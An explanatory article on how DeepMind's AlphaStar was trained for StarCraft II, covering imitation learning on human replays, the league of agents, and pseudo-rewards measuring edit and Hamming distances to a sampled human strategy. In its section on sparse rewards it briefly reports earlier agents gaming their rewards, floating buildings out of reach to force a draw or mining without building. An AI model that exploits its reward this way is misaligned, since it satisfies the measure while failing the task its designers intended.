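# Human-statistics pseudo-rewards and imitation regularization in AlphaStar

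## The StarCraft II problem and AlphaStar's training in outline

AlphaStar is a computer program built by the AI laboratory DeepMind to play the strategy video game StarCraft II. In 2019 it became the first program to reach Grandmaster, the top league of the game's official ranking, without simplified rules (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, 2019). AlphaStar learned mainly by reinforcement learning, in which it played an enormous number of games and an algorithm adjusted its neural network according to the results. Before this, the network was trained to imitate recorded human games. During reinforcement learning, it was also rewarded for following the strategy of a sampled human game and penalized for departing from the play it had learned by imitation. AlphaStar needed this human data because StarCraft II is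 hard to learn through self-play alone.

### The game

In the standard competitive form of Blizzard Entertainment's StarCraft II, two players face each other on a map. Each picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units, buildings and abilities. A player starts with a home base and a dozen workers (Choi 2020, *AlphaStar*). The workers gather minerals and vespene gas, which the player spends on more workers, buildings, technology research, further bases and an army. A player with no buildings left loses.

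Players call the economic side of this "macro" and the handling of individual units in battle "micro". The two compete for the same money and attention. Minerals spent on a worker bring in more minerals some minutes later, but they cannot also be spent on a fighting unit now, so every opening relies on a guess about what the opponent is doing. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings, and have to send scouts to see more.

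No opening is best against everything. An early attack tends to beat an opponent who has put everything into economic growth, early defences stop the early attack, and a player who went for growth overtakes one who built defences that were never tested. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's January announcement of a preliminary version, compares the game to rock-paper-scissors for this reason. During training, an agent that only learns to beat its latest opponent can cycle through such strategies for ever.

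StarCraft II also has a very large action space and long games. One AlphaStar action specifies what to do (out of several hundred action types), which units should do it, where on the map, and when to look at the game again. Vinyals and colleagues count roughly 10^26 possible choices at each step. A game lasts about ten minutes on average and takes thousands of actions over tens of thousands of time steps. The figure of 10^26 is a little misleading, since it depends on how the interface describes an action, and many of the choices are nearly the same, such as sending eleven units to a spot on the map or sending twelve. The length of the game is the harder part, because it may not be clear whether a building chosen in the second minute was a good choice until the armies meet in the eighth.

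### Learning from one number at the end

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability to each action an agent could take, given everything it has observed so far. AlphaStar's policy is a neural network with parameters θ, written π_θ(a_t | s_t, z), where a_t is the action at step t and s_t is the history of observations and actions up to that point. The input z, called the strategy statistic, summarizes the strategy of one human game.

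The *reward* is the number that the agent is trained to maximize. Vinyals and colleagues set it at +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, given only when the game ends. Many reinforcement-learning systems discount rewards, shrinking them a little for every step they lie in the future, which favours quick results. AlphaStar's developers used no discount because they wanted a win after forty minutes to count as much as a win after five.

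A *value function*, V(s_t, z), predicts the final reward from the current situation. With this reward it has a simple reading: the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. The *policy gradient* puts prediction and outcome together. After a game with final result R, the basic method moves the parameters in the direction

(R − V(s_t, z)) · ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t, z)

so that an action becomes more likely if the game went better than predicted from that point, and less likely if it went worse. AlphaStar's own updates are more elaborate, but they rest on this principle.

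In the formula, R is the same for every action in the game, so after a win the update makes thousands of actions more likely, including the blunders. Only the value function's changing predictions and the average over very many games separate the good actions from the bad. One of the developers' experiments shows how important those predictions are. During training, they gave the value function the opponent's observations as well as the agent's own. Without the opponent's observations, the average win rate against a fixed set of opponents fell from 82% to 22%.

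Designers often address such a sparse signal with *reward shaping*, which adds intermediate rewards to the task's own reward to make learning easier. OpenAI Five, the program that beat professionals at the team game Dota 2, learned with hand-crafted intermediate rewards, and Choi lists this as one of its differences from AlphaStar.

Earlier work on StarCraft II had run into problems with both approaches. In *StarCraft II*, the paper that opened the game to researchers as a test environment, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) trained agents against the easiest built-in opponent. Agents rewarded only for the final win, draw or loss never won a game. The most successful of them lifted their Terran buildings into the air, out of the opponent's reach, until the thirty-minute limit ended the game in a draw, which scored 0 instead of the −1 for a loss. Other agents were rewarded with Blizzard's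 running score, which gave much more frequent feedback. Most of these learned to leave their first workers mining and build nothing else. The score rises as a player mines and falls as a player loses units, but it doesn't change when the player spends minerals on buildings or troops, so it did nothing to encourage the purchases that win games. The rewards don't account for the whole failure, because the networks were small and trained for only 600 million steps, compared with ten billion in even the cut-down AlphaStar experiments.

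### Why undirected exploration fails

A learning algorithm can only reinforce what the agent has tried. In many problems, choosing actions with some randomness is enough to sometimes find better ones, which the policy gradient then reinforces. Vinyals and colleagues use a small example to explain why this fails in StarCraft. Suppose an agent has learned to build ground units and fight well with them, but by chance builds some aircraft instead. It has never practiced with aircraft, so it uses them badly and does worse than it would have with ground units. The update works as intended and makes the agent less likely to build aircraft, so its next attempt comes later and is just as clumsy.

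The agent would need a precise sequence of actions, thousands of steps long, to build the aircraft and use them well. Air play might be the better strategy in the end, but every short path towards it first makes the agent play worse.

Choi adds an example whose parts are easier to count. The Banshee is a Terran aircraft suited to harassing an opponent who has neglected certain defences, and it can turn invisible once the player has researched Cloak. To use it well, a player has to scout the opponent and notice the gap, construct a series of buildings, produce the Banshee, research Cloak, and then position the aircraft, pull it back, and cloak and uncloak it at the right moments. According to Choi, carrying out this plan with any one part missing is worse than never starting it.

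To illustrate with invented numbers, if the plan had eight components and random play hit on each of them independently in one game out of a hundred, all eight would occur together in one game out of 10^16. Even this estimate is optimistic, because each component is itself a sequence of actions, each chosen from 10^26 possibilities. In theory, methods of this family eventually reach an optimal policy, given sufficient exploration and some reasonable assumptions, but the difficulty is how long that would take.

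The losses also compound. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a second post under the same title that accompanied the journal article in October, describes a vicious circle in which ordinary reinforcement learning concentrates on the strategies that are easier to improve, and the neglected ones look weaker and weaker because the agent has stopped practising them. An agent can therefore lose strategies it once had, as well as miss the ones it never found. The same post says that an agent without prior knowledge has "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies, even with a strong training scheme. This is the developers' judgement about their own system, but the two cases make it easy to believe.

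### From imitation to the league

DeepMind's researchers therefore began by training a network for each race to predict the actions of human players in recorded games. The resulting supervised policy could already carry out a wide range of human strategies. Reinforcement learning started from this policy and used human play in two further ways. An agent earned pseudo-rewards for matching the strategy statistic z of a sampled human game, and it incurred a KL penalty that grew as its action probabilities moved away from those of the supervised policy.

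The remaining choice was which opponents to train against. The obvious scheme is *self-play*, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, as DeepMind's earlier programs for chess and Go had done. An agent learns fast this way, but in a game with rock-paper-scissors structure it can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating its latest version every time and forgetting how to beat the older ones. An older method, fictitious self-play, prevents this by training the agent against an even mixture of all its past versions, but it wastes many games on opponents the agent already beats nearly every time.

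Vinyals and colleagues built on this remedy with what they call the league, a population of agents in training together with frozen copies of their earlier selves. Their matchmaking rule, prioritized fictitious self-play, favours difficult opponents. In its default form, agent A meets frozen opponent B with a probability proportional to

(1 − P[A beats B])^p

where the exponent p sets how strongly the choice leans towards the hardest cases. With p = 1, an opponent that A beats 30% of the time turns up seven times as often as one that A beats 90% of the time, and one that A always beats does not turn up at all.

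Main agents were meant to beat every opponent, and they were the agents that later played humans. They spent 35% of their games on self-play and 50% on prioritized matches against all past players in the league. The remaining 15% were against past main agents they could no longer beat and past main exploiters.

Main exploiters had the narrower job of finding weaknesses in the main agents. They played against the current main agents, and also against earlier, easier versions when they were winning less than 20% of the time. A main exploiter did not need to be a good all-round player. If it found one trick that worked, the main agents would face that trick in training and have to learn to counter it.

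League exploiters were meant to find strategies that no player in the league could beat. They trained in prioritized matches against all past players, and main exploiters did not train against them.

A main exploiter reset to the supervised policy every time the league stored a frozen copy of it, and a league exploiter had a 25% chance of resetting each time the league stored a copy of it. The main agents never reset. Exploiters therefore kept restarting from a policy trained to imitate humans throughout training.

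The league had twelve agents, four for each race: one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. Each agent trained for 44 days, with 16,000 games running at the same time, and the league produced almost 900 frozen players. The league was meant to cope with rock-paper-scissors loops, in which each player beats the next, here at least 70% of the time. Among the frozen players, the researchers counted around three million loops that involved at least one exploiter and about 200 that involved only main agents.

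### Results on the ladder

DeepMind tested the three main agents on Battle.net, Blizzard's online matchmaking service, where they played under anonymous accounts against people who had agreed to take part in the experiment. The agents ran as the unconditional policy, with no human strategy supplied, and under limits meant to resemble a person's: a camera view of part of the map, and at most 22 actions in any five seconds. (The preliminary version that beat two professionals 5–0 each in December 2018 had looser limits and played only Protoss.)

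AlphaStar's final ratings, in Blizzard's MMR points, were 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg. All three are in the Grandmaster range and above 99.8% of ranked players. In the last round of thirty games per race, the Protoss agent won 25 and the other two won 18 each. Under the researchers' rating formula, the 440-point gap between Protoss and Zerg corresponds to a win probability of about 78% for Protoss. Thirty games is a small sample, and the win rate from 18 wins has a standard error of about nine percentage points. Vinyals and colleagues also note that, because opponents did not know whom they were facing, the test could not show how AlphaStar would fare against someone who played it repeatedly to find its weaknesses.

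These results date from 2019, and work on the game has since taken other routes. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) had AI coding agents write StarCraft II programs from scratch. Three programs written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 16, 5 and 12 of 16 games each against the highest level of the built-in opponent, which cheats. *JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the same model as a planner and paired it with a fast action selector. This system won both its games against the strongest built-in opponent that does not cheat and lost its one game at the next level up. Neither team tested against people, so their results cannot be compared with AlphaStar's ratings.

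The ladder ratings show that the whole combination worked. They provide little evidence of what the human-derived signals contributed, and in particular of whether those signals preserved a broad range of strategies through 44 days of training or only kept the agents close to what people already do. It is also unclear how to classify the signals. A reward for following a human's build order looks like reward shaping, which makes winning easier to learn, but an agent that collects this reward may also be learning to pursue a goal other than winning.

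## Training a starting policy on human replays

By 2017, DeepMind's researchers had some evidence that imitation could get past the obstacles that stopped reinforcement learning from scratch. In the paper where their reinforcement-learning agents never won a game, Vinyals and colleagues also trained networks to predict human actions from 800,000 ranked games. When these networks played, they built army units, and those trained on more replays built more. Playing full games, they outperformed reinforcement-learning agents trained on a small exercise in building marines, the basic Terran soldiers, even though the exercise had far fewer actions to choose from.

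AlphaStar's supervised policy also served as a fixed reference during reinforcement learning, so Vinyals and colleagues describe their primary goal at this stage as a diverse policy. That goal explains several choices that would look odd if they had only wanted the strongest possible imitator.

### From replays to training examples

A replay records the players' commands, which the game software can use to reconstruct the match. Each training example pairs one command with everything the player had observed before it. Vinyals and colleagues used 971,000 anonymized replays published by Blizzard. All came from players with an MMR above 3,500, the top 22%, and from a narrow range of game versions. Each race had its own policy network, with the same architecture as the later reinforcement-learning agents so that those agents could start with its parameters.

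*AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023), a later DeepMind study of agents that learn only from replays, measured the benefit of this specialization. A version of AlphaStar's supervised agent that played all three races won 75% of games against the strongest built-in opponent that does not cheat, while the networks that each played one race won 82%.

Each game provides many training examples. In the replays that Mathieu and colleagues used, an average game lasts about 15,000 steps of the game's internal clock, and a player acts on roughly one step in twelve. They kept only those steps, about 1,250 per player per game, and had the network also predict how long to wait before the next action. AlphaStar's developers did something similar. At that rate, 971,000 games seen from both sides would contain about 2.4 billion decisions.

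Most actions in human replays are routine. In the 2017 dataset, 43% of actions only moved the camera, while many others, such as constructing an engineering bay, hardly ever occurred. A network can therefore predict most of what people do and still be poor at predicting the few choices that define a strategy.

### What the loss rewards

The network chooses the parts of an action, such as its type, the units and the target, in sequence, and each choice can depend on the ones before it. If a^1, …, a^L are the parts of action a, the probability of the whole action is

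π_θ(a | s, z) = ∏_l π_θ(a^l | a^1, …, a^(l−1), s, z)

For each part, the training loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the human's choice and the policy's output. The KL divergence measures how far a probability distribution p is from another distribution q over the same options:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_x q(x) log( q(x) / p(x) )

It is zero when the two agree, and it grows when p gives little probability to options that q makes likely. A replay shows only one choice, x*, so here q gives probability 1 to x* and 0 to everything else. Every term of the sum except one disappears, which leaves

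KL(q ‖ p) = log( 1 / p(x*) ) = −log p(x*)

Minimizing this loss maximizes the probability of the human's choice. Because the probabilities of the parts multiply, their logarithms add, so the losses for all the parts of one action sum to −log π_θ(a | s, z). For example, if the policy gives probability 0.5 to the human's action type, 0.2 to the human's target, and 1 to everything else, the losses for the action type and target are 0.69 and 1.61. Their sum, 2.30, is −log 0.1, the loss for the whole action. By minimizing the total loss over the dataset, training searches for the parameters that make the recorded human actions most probable. Mathieu and colleagues write the loss directly in this form and compare it to training a language model to predict the next word. AlphaStar's developers also added a penalty on large network weights, a standard precaution against memorizing the training games.

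This loss also favours variety. Suppose that in some situation 70% of players expand their economy and 30% attack. A policy that copies these proportions has an average loss of about 0.61, while one that expands 99% of the time averages about 1.39, because its loss is large whenever a player attacks. The policy that reproduces the human frequencies, including those of unpopular choices, has the lowest loss.

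The loss does not depend on who won the game. A blunder by a player rated 3,600 counts as much as a good decision by a professional, and the policy learns to reproduce both. Mathieu and colleagues describe the resulting policy as a smoothed version of all the policies that generated the data.

### Playing with and without a target strategy

During this training, the network also received z, which records the player's build order and what the player had built or researched by the end of the game. The researchers extracted z from the replay the network was learning to imitate, so the network had information about what the player would do later. For example, a building placed two minutes into a game may be hard to predict from the observations alone, but easy to predict if z lists the aircraft the player later produced. To use z, the network has to learn which actions lead to which strategies.

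Vinyals and colleagues set z to zero in 10% of cases. The network then had to predict the next action from the observations alone, which it could do best by spreading its probability over the strategies that people pursue from that position. The network therefore learned two policies with one set of parameters. The conditional policy, π_θ(a | s, z), follows a given strategy, and the unconditional policy, π_θ(a | s, 0), chooses one freely. The unconditional policy played the ladder games.

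If z were never zeroed in training, the network could come to depend on it, and an all-zero input would be unlike anything it had seen. A separate unconditional network would have avoided this, but it would have doubled the number of networks, and the two would not have shared what they learned about controlling units. Vinyals and colleagues published no comparison with other proportions, so 10% is best read as a setting that worked.

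### Broad data first, expert data afterwards

A broad set of replays contains more examples of rare strategies, but also far more mediocre play. A strategy that appears in one game out of a thousand would appear about 970 times in 971,000 replays but only 16 times in 16,000, and a network has little chance of learning a long plan from 16 examples.

Vinyals and colleagues dealt with this by training in two stages. After training on the full dataset, they fine-tuned the policy, continuing from its learned parameters, on 16,000 winning replays with an MMR above 6,200. In Protoss against Protoss games, fine-tuning raised the win rate against the built-in Elite bot from 87% to 96%. According to DeepMind's January announcement, this bot plays at around the level of a human in Gold, one of the lower leagues, so the result is little evidence of how well the policy plays against strong opponents.

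Mathieu and colleagues tested the alternatives with a newer network that played all three races. They counted each player's side of a game as one episode and measured the win rate against the strongest built-in opponent that does not cheat.

| Main training data | Episodes | Fine-tuning data | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMR above 3,500, wins and losses | 2,776,466 | None | 84% |
| MMR above 6,000, wins and losses | 64,894 | None | 65% |
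| MMR above 6,000, wins only | 32,447 | None | 51% |
| MMR above 3,500, wins and losses | 2,776,466 | 21,836 winning episodes above 6,200 | 89% |

Training only on expert replays made the agent weaker, and using only the replays that experts won made it weaker still. The likely cause is that these sets are small, at 2.3% and 1.2% of the full dataset. In a separate test, Mathieu and colleagues found that a tenth of the full dataset was enough to come close to the best win rate, but that performance dropped markedly below that. They trained one model per setting, so a difference of a few points could be chance, but a fall from 84% to 51% is unlikely to be.

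They also re-tested AlphaStar's own race-specific networks, where fine-tuning raised the win rate from 82% to 94%. All of these results measure strength. They show that expert data works better as a second stage than as a replacement for the broad data, but not whether rare strategies survived the second stage. Fine-tuning on the games of a small elite could well have pushed the policy towards that elite's preferences. Vinyals and colleagues report that the fine-tuned agents could still build every unit in the game and that their play varied visibly between games. But building a unit is much easier than carrying out a strategy around it.

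Variety also makes the policy weaker, an effect Mathieu and colleagues measured without any retraining. They sharpened the policy's probabilities when it chose its actions, so that likely actions became likelier and unlikely ones rarer. This alone raised the win rate of their plain imitation agent from 84% to 88%, and that of the fine-tuned one from 90% to 95%. Sharpening helps because some of the unlikely actions a faithful imitator takes are mistakes. But it would also make unusual openings rarer, so it isn't worth doing if the policy's main purpose is to preserve them.

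### The supervised agents on the ladder

The fine-tuned agents played 30 games per race on Battle.net, each starting from a new, unranked account. They reached ratings of 3,947 for Terran, 3,607 for Protoss and 3,544 for Zerg. The average of 3,699 placed them above 84% of human players. With 30 evenly matched games, the researchers' rating formula implies a standard error of about 130 points per race. The gap between Protoss and Zerg could therefore easily be chance, and Terran's lead only suggests a real difference in strength.

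This was a strong result for a program that had never received a reward for winning. But the agents were rated about 2,500 points below the winners whose games were used for fine-tuning, all of whom were rated above 6,200. Under the rating formula, a player that far behind has almost no chance of winning a game. The agents' ratings were close to 3,500, the minimum for the full dataset.

### Errors that compound

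A well-known weakness of imitation learning helps to explain this gap. The network learns only from situations that people reached. When it plays on its own, it eventually does something a person would not have done, which leads to a situation that is less common in the replays. It has trained on fewer examples like this, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from anything it has seen.

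In February 2019, shortly after DeepMind presented the preliminary version of AlphaStar, Alex Irpan explained in *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2* why he had expected compounding errors to make imitation learning fail in StarCraft. If an imitator makes errors at an average rate of ε per step on the situations in its data, its total error over an episode of T steps grows in proportion to εT² in the worst case. Irpan takes this bound from a 2011 paper by Ross and colleagues.

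The square comes from assuming that one error puts the agent off course for the rest of the game. An error at step t then spoils the remaining T − t steps. If the chance of an error at each step is ε, adding up ε(T − t) over all steps gives about εT²/2 spoiled steps. With T = 1,250 decisions and one error in 10,000, the agent would make an average of 0.125 errors per game when tested on human situations. In its own games, it would make about 78 spoiled decisions on average in the worst case. Doubling the length of the game would double the errors on human situations to 0.25 but quadruple the spoiled decisions to about 312.

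The first version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, also started from imitation, but a game of Go has at most 200 to 250 moves. Irpan had assumed that games with thousands of decisions would need more human data than Blizzard could provide, and he did not expect imitation to work in StarCraft. He was surprised that it reached what he called Gold level. This probably understates the result, since DeepMind's announcement gave Gold as the level of the built-in opponent, which the imitation agent of the time beat in 95% of games.

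Irpan's explanation for the surprise was the variety of the data. In DAgger, the standard algorithm for correcting compounding errors, the learner plays, an expert says what to do in the situations the learner gets into, and those answers go into the training set. With a fixed archive of replays, there is no expert to ask. But Irpan guessed that a very large archive from players of many skill levels might already show what to do in many of these situations, because weaker players often get into trouble and the replays show how they try to get out of it. He had noticed something similar in his own work on robot grasping, where data collected with a little random variation produced clearly better policies.

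If Irpan is right, broad data helps with strength as well as diversity. The poor results of expert-only training in *AlphaStar Unplugged* fit this idea but don't establish it, because the expert sets were also much smaller.

Another experiment by Mathieu and colleagues shows that a network can predict human actions better than another and still play worse. They compared a network without memory to one with an LSTM, the type of memory that AlphaStar used. The LSTM network had a lower loss, meaning that it predicted human actions better, but it won only 70% of its games against the built-in opponent, compared with 84% for the network without memory. They found this surprising. One possible explanation is that the LSTM network learned to rely on what had happened earlier in the game. In a replay, the earlier actions are those of a competent person, but in the network's own games they include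 its own mistakes.

Using the results of the recorded games helps, but only to a limited extent. Mathieu and colleagues trained agents by imitation and then improved them using the wins and losses in the replays, without learning from any games the agents played themselves. Three of these agents beat the all-races version of AlphaStar's supervised agent in at least 90% of games. But the best had an Elo of 1,578 in their tests, hardly more than the 1,545 of AlphaStar's fine-tuned, race-specific supervised agents. The final AlphaStar, which had played its own games and learned from the situations its decisions produced, had an Elo of 2,968. It had also used several orders of magnitude more computing power, so the difference cannot be attributed to the source of the games alone.

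## Rewarding the agent for following a sampled human strategy

Once reinforcement learning begins, an agent can quickly lose strategies it learned by imitation. In the earlier example of ground units and aircraft, suppose the supervised policy wins 50% of its games with ground units and 20% with aircraft. The average reward is then 0 for ground play and −0.6 for air play, so an agent that learns only from results will build fewer and fewer aircraft, even if it would win 60% of its games with them after enough practice.

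Giving the network z as an input does not solve this problem by itself. The supervised policy has learned to build aircraft when z comes from a game with aircraft. But if ground units win more often, reinforcement learning will gradually teach the agent to ignore z and build ground units. AlphaStar's developers therefore added pseudo-rewards for following z. These rewarded the agent for building aircraft in some games even while it was still bad at using them. The reward for winning could then improve how it used them. Because z changed from game to game, the agent practised many strategies.

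### What z contains

Vinyals and colleagues extracted two things from each human replay, which together make up z:

z = (b, c), with b = (b_1, …, b_20) and c = (c_1, …, c_n)

The build order b lists in order the first 20 buildings and units the player constructed. The cumulative statistics c have one entry for each kind of unit, building, effect and upgrade. An entry is 1 if that kind was present at any point in the game and 0 otherwise.

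By this definition, z leaves out a lot. The build order records a sequence but no times, so a player who finishes it in three minutes and one who takes six have the same b. The cumulative statistics record whether a player had a certain type of aircraft, but not how many. Neither part records where the player put anything or when they attacked.

Fixing z still leaves the policy to fill in much of a strategy. In a cannon rush, for example, a Protoss player secretly builds Photon Cannons, which are normally defensive towers, next to the opponent's base. Vinyals and colleagues list this among the strategies they gave their validation agents by fixing z. But a player who builds early cannons at home could have much the same z, so to carry out the rush an agent has to rely on what it learned from replays about where people place cannons in such games, and on what it later learns about winning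 with them.

The 20 items also cover much less of the game if workers count, and the definition doesn't exclude them. Players build workers almost continuously in the opening minutes, so workers could fill more than half of the list and leave room for only a handful of buildings.

During pretraining, z came from the replay that the network was learning to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the agent played new games, and the developers randomly sampled z from human data. Their article does not specify the ratings of the players whose games they used, or whether they used only games that the player won. The player's race had to match the agent's, since a Protoss agent cannot construct Zerg buildings. Matching the map and the opponent's race would also make sense, because people choose their openings with both in mind, but the article does not specify whether the developers did so.

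The quality of the players probably matters less here than in imitation learning. An imitator copies a weak player's clumsy fighting along with the player's plan, whereas z contains only the plan, so an agent can follow it with far better control of its units than the player had. However, an agent that samples many bad plans spends much of its training on strategies that are not worth learning.

Choi points out that we could treat z as part of the agent's first observation. Each z then sets a slightly different task, which the agent knows from the start. One network learns all of these tasks, so what it learns about moving an army under one z is available under the others.

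### Measuring the distance between build orders

To reward an agent for following b, the developers measured how far its build order was from the target. They used the *edit distance*, which in its standard form is the smallest number of single-item insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one sequence into another.

Let x be the agent's build order and y the target, and let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i items of x and the first j items of y. Then D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j, since the only way to get from a sequence to an empty one, or back, is to delete or insert every item. All other values follow from

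D(i, j) = min{ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + [x_i ≠ y_j] }

The three options delete the agent's latest item, insert the target's latest item, or pair the two items. The term in square brackets is 1 if the paired items differ, because one must then replace the other, and 0 if they are the same.

Suppose a short Protoss target has five items: Pylon (powers other buildings), Gateway (produces ground troops), Assimilator (collects vespene gas), Cybernetics Core (unlocks better units) and Nexus (a new base). The agent builds an extra Gateway, so its first five items are Pylon, Gateway, Gateway, Assimilator, Cybernetics Core. The table shows the distance to the full target after each item, and the reward if the agent earns one point whenever the distance falls by one.

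| Latest item built | Distance to full target | Smallest set of changes that gives the target | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 5 | Insert all five items | |
| Pylon | 4 | Insert the other four | 1 |
| Gateway | 3 | Insert the other three | 1 |
| Gateway | 3 | Replace the extra Gateway with an Assimilator, insert the Core and Nexus | 0 |
| Assimilator | 3 | Delete the extra Gateway, insert the Core and Nexus | 0 |
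| Cybernetics Core | 2 | Delete the extra Gateway, insert the Nexus | 1 |

The agent earns nothing for the Assimilator, although it was the next item in the plan. Before the agent built it, one of the three changes needed was replacing the extra Gateway with an Assimilator. Now that change is deleting the extra Gateway, so the total is still three. The agent therefore misses a point twice because of the extra Gateway, once when it builds the Gateway and again at the next correct building. If it builds the Nexus next, and the comparison still includes a sixth item, the distance falls to 1 and stays there, because the agent cannot remove the extra Gateway from its history.

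The edit distance is useful because it tolerates small shifts. Comparing the two orders position by position would give three differences, since everything after the extra Gateway is one place late. In a 20-item order, one extra building in third place could make 18 positions differ, even though the agent followed the plan almost perfectly. The edit distance would be only 2, for deleting the extra building and inserting the plan's last item, which the agent had not reached within its first 20 items.

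These rewards also require comparing the agent's items with the whole target. If the agent's first three items were compared only with the target's first three, its first four with the target's first four, and so on, the distances in the example would be 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 2. The distance would start at zero and could only stay there or increase, so an agent that never built anything would keep a perfect score. Against the full target, an agent that builds nothing stays at a distance of 5 and earns no reward.

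Vinyals and colleagues write that the pseudo-rewards measure these distances, but their article gives no formula for turning a distance into a reward. One option is to reward each reduction as it happens, as in the table. Another is to compare the two orders once, at the end. If d_k is the distance after k items, and there is no discount, the rewards for the reductions add up to

(d_0 − d_1) + (d_1 − d_2) + … + (d_4 − d_5) = d_0 − d_5 = 5 − 2 = 3

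A single reward of −2 at the end would differ from this total by 5. That difference is the length of the target, which is the same whatever the agent does, so both schemes rank all build orders the same way. Whether either scheme leaves the best strategy for winning unchanged is a separate question, about policy invariance. Immediate rewards are easier to learn from because the agent gets a point right after it places the correct building. With a single final reward, the agent has to learn which of thousands of earlier actions affected it.

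There is some evidence for immediate rewards, though part of it is only a subscript in a diagram. In the training diagram of their journal article, Vinyals and colleagues label the reward for winning r_T, where T is the last step of the game, but give the pseudo-reward the subscript t, which stands for any step. *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a small re-implementation, based on the paper and its pseudocode, that also computes pseudo-rewards from the agent's trajectories. These are 64 steps long, so most end well before the game does. That would fit either a reward at each step or a reward that is zero until the last trajectory of the game.

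### Measuring the distance between cumulative statistics

The cumulative statistics have no order, so the developers compared them using the *Hamming distance*, the number of positions in which two lists of equal length differ. Yekun (2019), in notes on AlphaStar, defines it with a short function that checks that the two lists have equal length and then counts the mismatches. For yes-or-no entries, the distance between the target c and the agent's record c′ is

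H(c, c′) = Σ_i |c_i − c′_i|

In the following five-entry example, the target comes from a player who used Stalkers (ground units) and aircraft.

| Entry | Target | Agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalker (unit) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stargate (building that produces aircraft) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dark Shrine (building that unlocks invisible troops) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blink (upgrade that lets Stalkers teleport) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
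| Psionic Storm (effect that damages everything in an area) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The distance is 2: the agent never built a Stargate, and it used Psionic Storm when the human did not.

The agent can still correct the missing Stargate by building one, but it can't undo the Psionic Storm, because the record keeps everything that has been present and an entry never changes from 1 back to 0. At the start of the game the agent's record is all zeros, so the distance is 3, the number of 1s in the target. The first Stalker reduces the distance to 2 and Blink reduces it to 1, but the first Psionic Storm raises it to 2 again. If the developers rewarded each decrease in the distance and penalized each increase, the agent would receive +1, +1 and −1.

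The Hamming distance weights every entry equally, so a cheap building that almost every player constructs counts as much as the expensive one that defines the strategy. The distance does not reflect how much a choice costs, how early it has to be made or how strongly the rest of the plan depends on it. The build order supplies some of this information for the opening, but for the rest of the game the agent has only the list of what was present.

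Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the statistics required knowledge of StarCraft. They think the general idea, a variable that makes the agent explore different strategies, can be applied elsewhere. They also compare z to reward functions trained on human preferences. Those functions have to be learned, while AlphaStar's developers could calculate their distances directly from a replay, but only because they had already decided which features of a game make up a strategy.

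### Several value functions and one policy

AlphaStar had one value function that predicted the result of the game and a separate one for each pseudo-reward. All the rewards changed the same policy, so the separate value functions don't imply that the agent learned to win and to follow z as two separate skills.

To see how, let R_0 be the final result of a game and let R_1, R_2, … be the pseudo-rewards of each type that the agent still collects after step t. Each of these totals has a value function V_i that predicts it and a weight w_i. In the basic policy gradient, the combined update is

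Σ_i w_i (R_i − V_i) · ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t, z)

All the terms contain the same gradient, so the sum equals

(Σ_i w_i R_i − Σ_i w_i V_i) · ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t, z)

This is the ordinary update for a single reward, Σ_i w_i R_i, with a single prediction, Σ_i w_i V_i. The agent predicts each reward with a separate value function, but it still learns to maximize the weighted sum of the rewards.

For example, suppose an agent loses a game, which gives a reward of −1, and the value function had predicted −0.4 at some step. The result was 0.6 worse than predicted. From that step on, the agent collected 3 points for its build order when the prediction was 1, which is 2 better. If the weight on winning is 1 and the weight on the build order is 0.2, the sum is −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2, and the action taken at that step becomes less likely. If the weight on the build order is 0.4, the sum is −0.6 + 0.8 =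 0.2, and the action becomes more likely, even though the agent lost.

Vinyals and colleagues do not explain why they kept the value functions separate, but there are good practical reasons to. Rewards for the first 20 items stop once the agent has built them, while the result of the game may still be uncertain many minutes later. Separate functions can each learn one of these patterns, whereas a single function would have to predict their sum. They also make it easy to switch off one reward for a game without disturbing the predictions for the others.

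The value function for winning also receives z, which makes learning less noisy. Suppose again that the agent wins 20% of its games with an air strategy. Given the z for this strategy, the value function can predict −0.6 at the start. A loss is then 0.4 worse than predicted and a win is 1.6 better, so the agent learns most from the rare games in which the strategy worked. Without z, the value function would predict an average over all strategies, and much of the difference between prediction and result would come from which z the agent was given. In theory, this prediction does not change the average direction of the policy gradient, but it can greatly reduce the number of games needed to find that direction.

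AlphaStar's actual updates complicate this picture a little. *V-trace* corrects for the fact that the games used in an update come from a slightly older version of the policy. For fixed correction factors, its formula is also a weighted sum of rewards and predictions, so the different rewards still add up in the same way. *UPGO*, short for upgoing policy update, is different. It replaces the result R with an upgoing return:

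G_t = r_t + G_{t+1}, if Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}, z) ≥ V(s_{t+1}, z)

G_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}, z), otherwise

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and Q estimates the return after a particular action. As long as the agent's next action is at least as good as the value function predicted, UPGO uses what actually happened afterwards. Once the agent takes a worse action, UPGO uses the prediction instead, so that a later mistake does not count against earlier good play.

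UPGO returns computed separately for following z and for winning need not add up to the return for the sum of the two rewards, because an action can be better than predicted for one and worse than predicted for the other. The article describes UPGO using the reward for winning, and it is unclear from its description of the overall loss whether each pseudo-reward also had a UPGO loss.

### How often the rewards were active

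Each type of pseudo-reward was active with a probability of 25%. The article does not give the number of types and refers to supplementary files for such details. There must have been at least two, since the developers used one distance for build orders and another for cumulative statistics. They could also have split the cumulative statistics, for example into one reward for units and buildings, one for effects and one for upgrades, which would make four types in total.

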